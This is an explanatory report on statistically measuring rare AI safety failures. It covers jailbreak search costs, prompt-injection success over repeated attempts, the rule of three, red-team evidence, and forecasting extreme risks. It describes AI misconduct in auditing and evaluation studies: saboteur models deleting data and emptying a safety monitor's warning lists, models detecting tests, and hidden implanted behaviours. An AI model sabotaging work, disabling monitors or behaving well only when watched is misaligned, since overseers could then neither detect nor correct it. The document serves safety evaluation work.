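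Hours of expert work will probably become less useful as a measure of effort, because computers now do much of the searching. *The Star*'s "Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI" (2026) describes AISI's testers using an algorithm to send a model thousands of questions and prompts until its safeguards failed. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Running such a program takes very little of an expert's time but may cost a lot of money.

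Developers also automate the search. OpenAI says it used more than 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on a single GPU, to look for universal jailbreaks in its GPT-5.6 models.

### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in California, measures search effort in dollars. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models in July 2026 on requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and about cyberattacks. They collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, which can be combined in over 100 million ways. They tried 1,000 random combinations on each model.

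A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least three quarters of the requests in at least one of the five subjects. To save money, the researchers first tried each combination on eight requests per subject. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 new requests, and if it passed that round too, they tried it on the full set of 72.

The results fell into two groups:

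| | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Average cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | over $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The $58 is FAR.AI's total spending on Grok divided by the 63 jailbreaks it found, so the total was about $3,650. An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost to someone who tries combinations one at a time and stops at the first success. This attacker tests each combination on eight requests, drops it if it does poorly, and otherwise confirms it on about a hundred. The estimate is higher when the working jailbreaks are all variations on one idea, because there are fewer separate weaknesses to find.

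These choices change the price a great deal. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives an average cost of $24 for cyberattacks with Grok. The cost is $206 for an attacker who stops at the first success, and $954 for one who skips the quick test and runs every combination on the full hundred requests. That is a 40-fold range for one model and one subject, so no single figure is the price of breaking Grok. The order of the models is much more reliable. Grok was the cheapest to break under every setting the researchers tried, followed by Gemini, and the other two were the most expensive.

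The announcement also says that a $58 attack extracted harmful information "across every domain we tested". The technical report doesn't support this. A jailbreak counted if it worked in only one subject, and the random search found none that met the standard for biology on any of the four models, including Grok. Even the weakest model was better defended in biology than in other subjects, which fits AISI's finding about biological misuse.

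### Putting a price on nothing

Timm and colleagues found no working jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they could not divide the money spent by the number found and used a statistical bound instead. If searches of this size found three working jailbreaks on average, about 95% of them would find at least one, so a search that finds none is good evidence that the average is below three. At an average of exactly three, each jailbreak would cost $14,200 to find. The cost is higher if working jailbreaks are rarer, and if none exist, no search will find one, however much is spent.

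The bound mainly reflects how much testing FAR.AI did. The report gives the same bound, $14,200, for every combination of model and subject where the search found nothing, including Grok on biology. This doesn't mean that Grok's biological safeguards are as strong as Claude's. If FAR.AI had tried ten times as many combinations on the same models and still found nothing, the bound would have been about ten times higher.

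It is also a bound on the *average* cost, and a lucky attacker pays less. If the average were exactly $14,200, about one attacker in ten would find a jailbreak before spending $1,420.

Errors by the automated judge may account for some of the zeros. FAR.AI's staff labelled 600 answers by hand, mostly from earlier models, and found that the judge missed 23.6% of the real successes. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 76% on average, barely above the 75% needed to count. For biology, the judge missed 33%, so a perfect jailbreak would score about 67% and usually fall short. Some jailbreaks did meet the standard for biology on an older version of Grok, but the judge's errors still make the absence of biological jailbreaks in the random search weaker evidence than it looks.

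This problem probably doesn't explain the gap between the two groups of models, because labellers found no real successes when they checked 200 random attempts on earlier Claude and GPT models by hand.

A model can resist every universal jailbreak in a test and still have failures. Timm and colleagues also gave each model the harmful requests ten times each without any jailbreak. Of 180 technically detailed requests, Grok gave at least one harmful answer to 15, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini to one each, and Claude Fable 5 to none. Sol's result could be the judge's mistake. If it isn't, repeating a request was enough to get a harmful answer from Sol, even though a search with over 1,000 combinations found no universal jailbreak for it.

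OpenAI's own tests make Sol look less robust than the leaderboard does. OpenAI reports that Sol refused 59% of requests in a set of cyberattack jailbreaks, compared with 91.5% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI gives these figures while discussing the model's training, so they probably exclude the filters and monitoring around it, whereas FAR.AI attacked the complete service. OpenAI may also have chosen especially difficult jailbreaks. Either way, the effort needed to break a product depends on its filters as well as on the model.

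### Success by number of attempts

A single price or time gives one point on the curve $\text{ASR}(b)$. Anthropic has published more points on this curve for *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides hostile instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email. The agent may follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's.

VentureBeat reports figures from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a model that Anthropic released in February 2026 and has since replaced with stronger ones. When the model operated a computer through its screen, with extended thinking turned on, these were the success rates:

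| | Without extra safeguards | With extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 attempt | 17.8% | – |
| 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |

The attack usually fails in the first row, but with 200 attempts it usually succeeds, even against the safeguards. An attacker needs fewer than 200 attempts to succeed half the time, with or without the safeguards, though these figures don't show how many fewer.

The curve is much flatter than the formula for independent attempts predicts. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, 98% of attacks would have succeeded by the 20th attempt, but more than a fifth had still failed after 200. Some attacks must have been much harder than others, or later attempts must have repeated the mistakes of earlier ones.

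The effort needed to find a successful prompt injection also depends on the product the agent is used in. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts without any extra safeguards. A company that uses the model for coding therefore can't rely on results from screen use, or vice versa.

How hard it is to make 200 attempts depends on the attack. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a weapon has to send each attempt from an account, which the developer can ban. An attacker who plants instructions on web pages can instead wait for strangers' agents to read them. Each visit is another attempt that requires almost nothing more from the attacker, and the accounts at risk belong to the victims. But this attacker may not learn which attempts failed or why, which makes the attack harder to improve.

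### Skill and tools

Expertise can greatly reduce search effort. Besides the random combinations, FAR.AI tested 500 that one experienced red-teamer assembled from the same building blocks. On Grok, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. The expert hadn't tailored the combinations to any particular model, and Timm and colleagues expect tailoring them to produce more jailbreaks.

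The expert mostly succeeded where random search had also done well. Across the ten pairings of the two weaker models with the five subjects, the two methods' success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93. Low-effort random tests may therefore be a good guide to where a weak model is weakest. They are little help in judging whether a strong model is safe from experts, because neither method found any failures in the strong models to compare.

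FAR.AI tested GPT-5.5 with the same random and expert combinations and found no universal jailbreak on any subject, although AISI had earlier found one for cyberattacks in six hours. The difference may be due to OpenAI's updates after AISI's test or to the testers' methods. FAR.AI deliberately excluded attacks that adapt to the model's replies, and these are often the most powerful. A cost of over $14,200 for random search offers little assurance if an adaptive attacker can break a model in a day.

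Neither organisation's figures measure how much effort a beginner would need. AISI expects a novice to take far longer than its experts to develop a jailbreak like the seven-hour one. The seven hours also exclude the years the team spent building its tools and learning what tends to work. Timm and colleagues say their dollar figures assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, and are more useful for comparing models than as absolute prices.

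A real attacker faces obstacles that an authorised tester may not. OpenAI says it applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk and monitors those users' activity across a wider context. Hundreds of failed attempts may attract attention long before one succeeds. A test that lets the red team keep trying without consequences would then underestimate the effort needed in practice, especially for an attacker who can't easily get new accounts.

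The effort needed to find a failure can also fall after a model's release, even if the model doesn't change. Davies said that his team had developed more sophisticated attacks every time defenders had made progress. If a developer measures seven hours at release, that figure applies only to the methods available then, and the developer has to repeat the search to learn how long the attack takes a year later.

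### After somebody publishes the attack

The effort needed to find a failure falls most when somebody shares a jailbreak, because others can then copy it instead of searching for their own. A universal jailbreak is especially useful to share because each user can apply it to their own requests.

Suppose the expert who broke the invented assistant in seven hours publishes the jailbreak. The assistant otherwise fails once a day. If 200 people a day each use the jailbreak in one conversation, with success 80% of the time, the number of additional failures is

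$$200 \times 0.8 = 160 \text{ a day}.$$

The assistant now fails about 161 times a day instead of once. Prevalence has risen from one in 10 million to about one in 62,000, although the model has not changed. Finding the failure from scratch may still take seven hours, but nobody has to do that now. The expert's work comes to less than three minutes for each of the first day's 160 extra failures, and to about five seconds per extra failure after a month.

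How long this lasts depends on the developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn about it. If the assistant's developer blocked the published jailbreak after three days, the assistant would already have failed 480 extra times, more than it would otherwise fail in a year. But a fix that blocks only the published wording may not last. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public jailbreaks to work poorly because developers block the popular ones, so they adapted the underlying ideas into new prompts, and many of those worked.

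A jailbreak that stays private could last much longer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that researchers who find one lack a safe and reliable channel for reporting it to the companies, while people who find flaws in ordinary software have had such channels for decades.

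## What a test that finds no failures shows

AdvBench is a widely used list of 520 harmful requests. Suppose a developer gives each request to a new model once, and the judge flags none of the answers. The model may never fail, or it may fail occasionally and have happened not to fail during the test. The result still makes a high failure rate unlikely.

### The rule of three

If each answer has the same probability $p$ of being a failure, independently of the others, the chance of no failures in $n$ answers is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

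$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Hanley and Lippman-Hand gave doctors this "rule of three" in a 1983 paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues repeated it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) for surgeons who report operations without a death, and recommended it for samples of more than 30.

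For 520 prompts, the bound on the failure rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. A model with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all 520. This doesn't mean that the failure rate is below 0.57% with 95% probability.

Models with lower but still worrying failure rates often pass. A model that fails one time in 1,000 passes with probability $0.999^{520}$, or 59%. The invented assistant fails in one in 10,000 conversations on dangerous subjects, so it would pass a test of 520 such conversations 95% of the time. Its developer could then report an upper bound of 0.57%, which would allow 57 failures among each day's 10,000 dangerous conversations, although the true number is one.

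Two models that show no failures on the same test get the same upper bound on their failure rates, even if one fails a hundred times as often as the other. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compared a model before and after further training. Samples of 2,000 answers typically contained no failures from either version, so finding out whether the training had made failures rarer required a far larger sample or a way to estimate rates too small to observe.

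The bound also depends on the judge. If the judge catches a share $t$ of the failures, the bound rises to about $3/(nt)$. The worst judge that Gao tested caught 6% of harmful answers. With that judge, the bound after a clean result on 520 prompts would be almost 10%.

### What people believed beforehand

The rule of three does not take into account anything known before the test, so its bound can look absurd. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A contrast agent, a substance used in medical scans, causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients. A new agent has caused none in its first 167 patients. The rule gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new agent's risk, twelve times the old agent's risk, although nothing suggests that the new agent is worse.

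Winkler and colleagues propose starting from a belief about the new agent's risk and updating it with Bayes' rule. In their example, the starting estimate is 0.15%, with a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, the estimate falls to 0.022%.

A sevenfold drop is large for a test of 167 patients, and it happens mostly because the curve used for the starting belief already put most of the probability very close to zero. A developer who expects a new model to be safe could similarly choose a starting belief that makes a modest test look impressive. One way to avoid this is to report how far the result should shift any starting belief and let readers supply their own.

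### How far belief should shift

Kaur calculates this shift by comparing two hypotheses. Either the model is unsafe and fails at rate $p$, or it is acceptable and fails half as often. By Bayes' rule, a clean result on $n$ prompts multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n.$$

At a rate of one in 1,000, 520 clean prompts multiply the odds by 0.77. Someone who thought the model had a 50% chance of being unsafe should now think 44%. At a rate of one in 100, the multiplier is 0.073, and 50% falls to 7%. The rarer the failure, the less a clean result shows:

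| Failure rate if the model is unsafe | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that it is unsafe after 520 clean prompts, starting from 50% | 7% | 44% | 49% | 50% |
| Clean prompts needed to halve the odds | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Clean prompts needed to cut the odds to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Clean prompts needed to cut the odds to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |
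| Prompts needed so that an unsafe model passes less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |

How large a shift is enough depends on the costs of a wrong decision.

The evidence is weak partly because the unsafe model is being compared with one that fails half as often, and the two are hard to tell apart. Comparing it with a model that never fails doesn't help much. If an unsafe model fails on one prompt in 1,000, 520 prompts without a failure would still only lower the chance that the tested model is unsafe from 50% to 37%.

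Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are large enough to test for common failures but far too small for rare ones. The largest of the eight test sets in the paper has 2,100 questions. Assuming a budget of at most 100,000 independent trials, a clean result can halve the odds only if the unsafe rate is above about one in 72,000. OpenAI graded about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4, so a company with a lot of traffic can exceed that limit, at least for failures that occur in ordinary use.

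Showing that one model is safer than another takes more prompts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, a developer needs about 3,700 prompts for each model.

### One failure against none

The same comparison shows what a single failure is worth. Exactly one failure in $n$ prompts multiplies the odds by

$$\Lambda_1 = 2\left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^{n-1}.$$

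With 520 prompts and a rate of one in 1,000, this is 1.54, so one failure raises the odds by more than a clean result lowers them. For much rarer failures, one failure almost doubles the odds, and a clean result barely changes them.

A clean result and a single failure are equally strong evidence at a rate of about one in 750. Above that rate, the clean result is stronger. At 1%, for example, it is 1.4 times as strong, according to the paper. Kaur uses this to argue against dismissing benchmarks.

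At that rate, a single failure and a clean result both favour the acceptable model, because an unsafe model would fail about five times in 520 prompts and an acceptable one between two and three times. A single failure cuts the odds that the model is unsafe to about a seventh of what they were, and a clean result cuts them to about a fourteenth. A clean result is stronger evidence of safety than one failure is of danger only if the unsafe model's failure rate is between one in 750 and about one in 375.

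### When a skilled team finds nothing

A fixed list is a poor way to look for rare failures, since most of its prompts would draw no failure even from an unsafe model. A skilled red team can do much better. Let $q_1$ be the chance that a red team breaks a model that is unsafe, and $q_0$ the chance that it breaks one that is acceptable. If it attacks a model in $n$ independent campaigns and never succeeds, the odds that the model is unsafe change by a factor of

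$$\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n.$$

Suppose a team can break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were, so a 50% chance becomes 10%. If an unsafe model failed on one prompt in 1,000, a test using a fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts with no failures to lower the odds as much.

Another team might break 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones. When this team fails to break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall only to two thirds of their previous value, so a 50% probability becomes 40%. Even five clean campaigns by this team are weaker evidence that a model is acceptable than one by the more discriminating team, although both teams break the same share of unsafe models. Readers therefore can't judge the strength of a red team's clean result from its attack success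 rate alone.

Kaur describes the value of a red team as depending on the gap between $q_1$ and $q_0$. The gap is a good guide in these examples, but the formula uses the ratio of the two chances of finding nothing. A team that breaks 99% of unsafe models and 90% of acceptable ones has a gap of only nine points, yet a clean result from it divides the odds that the model is unsafe by ten. Such a team rarely gets a clean result, and when it does break a model, that is almost no evidence about whether the model is unsafe.

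AISI's red team may be close to that position, since it has found universal jailbreaks in every system it examined. A time limit could make its successes more informative. If a team breaks nearly everything within a week but only the weaker models within an hour, a one-hour campaign has a much lower $q_0$ than a week-long one.

### Testing the red team

Evaluators can estimate $q_1$ by having the red team attack a model they know to be unsafe, which Kaur calls a positive control. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their red teams catch them.

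Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, ran such a test at Anthropic. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and added two benign versions. An automated agent then tested all five models. A researcher who didn't know which were which had two hours to review the results and identified all five correctly. In one transcript, a saboteur had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, and stopped the crashes by emptying the monitor's lists of warning signs.

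Working alone, the automated agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the incriminating transcripts from the other two, but averaging hid those scores among thousands of others, many from transcripts that showed milder misbehaviour. A developer who published only the averages could have reported a clean result for both.

Five models are too few to estimate either rate precisely. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, catching all three saboteurs is compatible with a $q_1$ as low as 37%, and raising no false alarms on the other two models is compatible with a $q_0$ as high as 78%. Treutlein and colleagues also hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, and a model that hides its sabotage would presumably be more likely to pass.

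*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an automated red-teaming agent found 7 of 10 behaviours that Anthropic researchers had implanted in test models. If that is its $q_1$, a clean report from the agent lowers the odds of a failure by a factor of 3.3 at most, and by less if it ever raises false alarms. Outside evaluators can now run similar tests with *AuditBench* (2026), a public set of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret loyalty to a country. The models received adversarial training because some of them otherwise disclosed their hidden behaviour too readily to be realistic.

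A test that finds no failures is harder to interpret without a known failure to check the test against. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave four models from Anthropic and OpenAI chances to sabotage safety research at a simulated AI company. An automated judge flagged some transcripts, but people reviewed a sample of these and found only false alarms. The researchers had no confirmed case of sabotage to tune the judge on, so they relied on human review. They acknowledge that they might have missed a model that sabotages research only when it is confident it won't be caught.

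When Souly and colleagues let the models reason before answering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases, and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, $q_1$ is lower for that model than for a control that doesn't detect the test. Running more tests of the same kind adds little evidence, because the model can pass all of them in the same way.

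### Related prompts

The rule of three assumes independent trials, and AdvBench's 520 prompts may amount to far fewer. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) found that over 45% of them were near-copies of another prompt on the list. By a looser standard of similarity, only 11% had no similar prompt on the list, compared with 94% in an equally large sample of school maths problems.

If the 520 prompts formed 52 groups of ten, and a model failed on either all or none of the prompts in each group, the test would contain only 52 trials. The bound would rise from 0.57% to 5.6%, and a model that fails on one group in 1,000 would pass 95% of the time instead of 59%.

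Real prompts are usually less closely related than that. Survey statisticians divide $n$ by the *design effect*, $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the average group size and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, 520 prompts give about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the bound is roughly 2%. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, tested a method that automatically groups prompts by meaning. On the adversarial benchmarks they studied, the usual calculation overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

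This correction is harder after a clean result, because evaluators can't estimate $\rho$ when nothing failed. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, widens the margin of error according to how scores within a group vary together. If every score is zero, the formula gives a margin of zero because nothing varies. Evaluators then need to estimate $\rho$ from other data, such as the results of a weaker model that fails on some of the same prompts. The choice of method also matters when there are some failures. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) compared several methods on simulated tests with grouped questions. Only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups gave intervals that contained the true value as often as they should across different sample sizes.

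Repeated answers to one prompt raise the same problem. Kaur cites a 2023 model card in which Anthropic reported sampling five answers from Claude 2 for each of 328 prompts. For four prompts, the judge considered at least one answer more harmful than a standard refusal. The test had 1,640 trials if Claude 2 resembled the diffuse model, which fails equally often on everything, but only 328 if it resembled the concentrated model, which always fails on a few inputs, because repeating a prompt would then add no information. The card doesn't give the number of harmful answers, so readers can't calculate the share of answers that failed.

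### Long campaigns

An expert who sends a model 100 messages, adapting each one to the last reply, has run one trial. If the expert starts with an idea that can't work, all 100 messages may fail for the same reason. A second independent trial has to start from scratch, with a different person or an automated attacker that has no memory of the first run. Kaur thinks the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the analysis in their own favour is to count each message as a trial.

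The mistake matters because a hundred clean trials would put the upper bound on the red team's chance of success at 3%, while one clean trial puts it at 95%. Getting the bound below 10% takes 29 clean campaigns, or about 200 hours of work at seven hours each. A single campaign can still be strong evidence, but only if evaluators already know how often the red team breaks unsafe models and how often it breaks acceptable ones.

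Automated tests can also make it hard to count independent trials. In AISI's sabotage study, the model running the test could rewind a conversation and try another approach if the tested model refused or suspected a test. One run could therefore contain several branches with a shared beginning. To account for this, Souly and colleagues measured outcomes on the last branch, on any branch, and as an average over all branches. These measures can differ a great deal for refusals or suspicions of a test. If no branch contains a failure, all three are zero, but the number of independent trials is closer to the number of runs than to the number of branches.

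### Test inputs unlike real use

Even with independent prompts and a perfect judge, the bound applies only to inputs drawn from the same distribution, $Q$, as the test inputs. A test that finds no failures limits the average of $p(x)$ over $Q$, while prevalence is the average of $p(x)$ over $D$, the distribution of inputs in real use.

A model's failure rate on a test can be zero even when its failure rate in real use is high. Suppose a model always fails on one kind of input and never on anything else. If that kind makes up 90% of real use but never appears in the test distribution $Q$, the test will find no failures, even though the model fails on 90% of real inputs. Drawing more prompts from $Q$ wouldn't help. A test that finds no failures therefore puts no upper limit on prevalence unless evaluators also assume something about how the test relates to real use.

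Language is a realistic example. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, tested Llama-3.1-8B with 75 harmful requests in English and got no unsafe answers, which gives an upper bound of 3.9% on the rate of unsafe answers. Machine translations of the same requests into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog produced 35 unsafe answers in 375 tries, or 9.3%.

The 375 tries are not independent, since each request appears five times. But when each language is compared with English separately, which avoids that problem, the gap is still unlikely to be due to chance in any of the five languages. A bigger worry is that the judge was a small model and no native speaker checked its verdicts, so some of the 35 failures may be false alarms. Passing the English test also doesn't prove that the model is safe in English. At the 1.6% failure rate that Angell and colleagues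 measured for the same model, it would pass a 75-prompt test about 30% of the time.

One assumption that would restore a bound is that no input is more than $c$ times as common in real use as in the test. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[p(x)] \le c\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}[p(x)],$$

and 520 clean prompts give a bound of about $3c/520$. If $c$ is 10, that is 5.7%. If people use the model in Hindi and the test contains no Hindi, no value of $c$ is large enough. OpenAI's method of replaying recent conversations keeps $c$ small for the kinds of traffic it samples, which is its main advantage over a fixed list.

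Kaur compared two popular benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with ordinary chat, using 9,089 questions from a public collection of chatbot conversations. Measuring similarity by word counts and by a neural network's representation of meaning gave nearly the same results. Prompts within the benchmarks were more than three times as similar to each other as to the chat questions. The two benchmarks also differed from each other about as much as they did from chat, so agreement between them wouldn't show that either represents real use.

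This distance doesn't measure how much failure rates differ, since a model might handle two very different prompts equally well. It also concerns only ordinary chat, whereas benchmark designers want to imitate attackers, and a good imitation should look unlike everyday questions. Golchin and Wetter doubt that these benchmarks imitate attackers well, because phrases such as "without getting caught" recur, and even an unskilled attacker would seldom announce a crime so openly. That is plausible, but they had no collection of real attacks to compare with. Kaur knows of no large public one, and thinks building it should take priority over enlarging existing benchmarks.

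## Rare failures in large deployments

A failure that never appears in testing can still happen every day once enough people use the model. If each use fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the expected number of failures in $n$ uses is $np$, and the chance of at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^n \approx 1-e^{-np}.$$

The same formula gave an attacker's chances over repeated tries at one goal, but here the tries come from everyone who uses the model. For the invented assistant, which fails in one conversation in 10 million, it gives:

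| Conversations | 1 million | 10 million (one day) | 30 million | 1 billion (100 days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 0.1 | 1 | 3 | 100 |
| Chance of at least one | 9.5% | 63% | 95% | all but certain |

For a popular product, whether the model will ever fail in use depends on whether the prevalence of failures, $p$, is far below $1/n$. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) conclude that safe deployment depends on how often such failures might occur, not on whether they can occur.

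In a large enough deployment, some response is certain to fail, but there may be no input that makes the model fail reliably. The diffuse model, which fails once in a million times on every input, would produce about 1,000 failures in a billion uses.

An improvement can also reduce the number of failures much more than it reduces the chance of at least one. If the assistant's developer cuts prevalence tenfold, a billion conversations will contain about 10 failures instead of 100. That prevents 90% of the harm, but the chance of at least one failure is still 99.995%. To get that chance below 5%, the developer would have to reduce prevalence to about one in 20 billion. The chance of at least one failure matters more for harms that a single failure can cause, and the number of failures matters more for other harms.

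The expected number of failures is $np$ even when failures are related, but the formula for the probability of at least one failure assumes they are independent. Suppose the assistant's failures come only in bursts of 100, because a popular post sends many people to the same bad prompt. A billion conversations would still contain an average of 100 failures, or one burst, but there would be a 37% chance of no burst and therefore no failures.

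The number of answers per request can change which model looks safer. Angell and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B when each request got only a few answers. With more than about 1,000 answers per request, the order reversed.

### Measuring what nobody has seen

By the rule of three, a tester would need to run the assistant on about 30 million randomly chosen conversations for a 95% chance of seeing a failure, far more than OpenAI replayed. Researchers have therefore turned to statistical methods for rare events, which engineers and financial analysts already used.

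An early example for neural networks is *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2019), which estimates what share of the inputs in a given set violate a required property, such as keeping the same label when an image changes slightly. Formal verification checks only whether any input violates the property, so a network with one violation fails just as a network with millions does. Estimating the share makes it possible to compare the two.

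The method, *multilevel splitting*, reaches a rare event in stages. The tester scores random inputs by how close they come to a violation, keeps the closest tenth, generates new inputs similar to those, and repeats the process with the new inputs. If violations appear after six such stages, their probability is about $0.1^6$, or one in a million. With 1,000 inputs per stage, this estimate takes thousands of inputs instead of millions.

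Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, applied the same idea to 12 language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate the probability that a prompt triggers an extremely long answer. Their prompts were random strings of tokens, and the probabilities changed a good deal when they generated the strings differently. They say the figures are for comparing models under controlled conditions and don't estimate prevalence in deployment.

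Splitting requires a score for how close a run came to failure. Answer length provides one because it varies by degree. But deleting a database is all-or-nothing, and the log of a session in which an agent didn't delete one may not show how close it came.

### Forecasting from the worst queries

Jones and colleagues score near misses by elicitation probability, the chance that a query produces a failure. The score can distinguish a query with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure from one with a one-in-a-million chance, even when neither fails during testing. Anthropic illustrates the practical risk with a jailbreak that seems useless after thousands of attempts in testing but works after a million in deployment.

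The paper defines three measures of risk for a deployment with queries $x_1, \dots, x_n$:

- *Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among them, $\max_i p(x_i)$.
- *Behaviour frequency*, as before, is the share of queries with an elicitation probability above $\tau$.
- *Aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once, $1-\prod_i (1-p(x_i))$.

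A million queries to the diffuse model have an aggregate risk of 63%, but the worst-query risk is one in a million. The concentrated model always fails on one input in a million, so a million queries have a 63% chance of including at least one of those inputs. If they do, worst-query risk and aggregate risk are both 100%.

To forecast these quantities, the researchers first convert each elicitation probability into a score:

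$$\psi = -\log(-\log p).$$

The logarithms are natural. A score can be any real number, so converting any score the method forecasts back with $p = e^{-e^{-\psi}}$ gives a valid probability.

The next step relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random draws follows one of three families of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that it is the family called Gumbel. Let $Q(n)$ be the score that only one query in $n$ reaches. For a Gumbel tail, $Q(n)$ and the logarithm of $1/n$ lie on a straight line when $n$ is large:

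$$\log\frac{1}{n} = aQ(n) + b.$$

The researchers fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger values of $n$. Solving for the score gives

$$Q(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a},$$

where $a$ is negative. The paper prints this with $\log n - b$ in place of $\log n + b$, which doesn't follow from the line before it.

An invented example shows what the straight line means. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million ($10^{-6}$), and the single worst has one in 10,000 ($10^{-4}$). A tenfold increase in queries has shrunk the exponent from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. On a straight line, every further tenfold increase shrinks it by the same factor:

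| Queries | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst elicitation probability | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 460 | 1 in 60 | 1 in 15 | 1 in 6 |

In this example, the line passes through one in 10,000 at 1,000 queries, but the printed formula would give 99%. The researchers' forecasts would have been useless if calculated this way, so the mistake is presumably only in the text.

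### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. Anthropic has since replaced these models, so the results are evidence about the method rather than about current models.

The researchers picked 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each question, a version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out the answer. The researchers then used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

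Sampling thousands of answers to every query would have taken too much compute, so most experiments instead used the model's probability of writing one particular sentence that answers the query, or a key word in that sentence. Calculating this probability takes a single pass through the model and avoids errors by a judge, but it misses any answer that is worded differently.

They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores and reads the extremes off the curve. Because this is the same as assuming that $-\log p$ has a log-normal distribution, they call it the log-normal method. These were the average errors, as factors:

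| Forecast | Ten highest scores | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 47 | 235 |
| Behaviour frequency | 6 | 4,500 |
| Aggregate risk (from 1,000 queries) | 19 | 333 |

The average error was 47-fold, but the errors were very uneven. The forecast of worst-query risk was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 2,500 on average. Many of these probabilities were so small that even an error of a large factor was small in absolute terms, and the average absolute error was below 0.02.

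The direction of the errors also matters, because a forecast that is too low makes a system look safer than it is. The log-normal method's forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method based on the ten highest scores. The log-normal method fits a bell curve to all the queries, so it mostly reflects the ordinary ones, which reveal little about the worst. Its average error on behaviour frequency rose from about 2,000-fold to 11,000-fold as the test grew from 100 to 1,000 queries.

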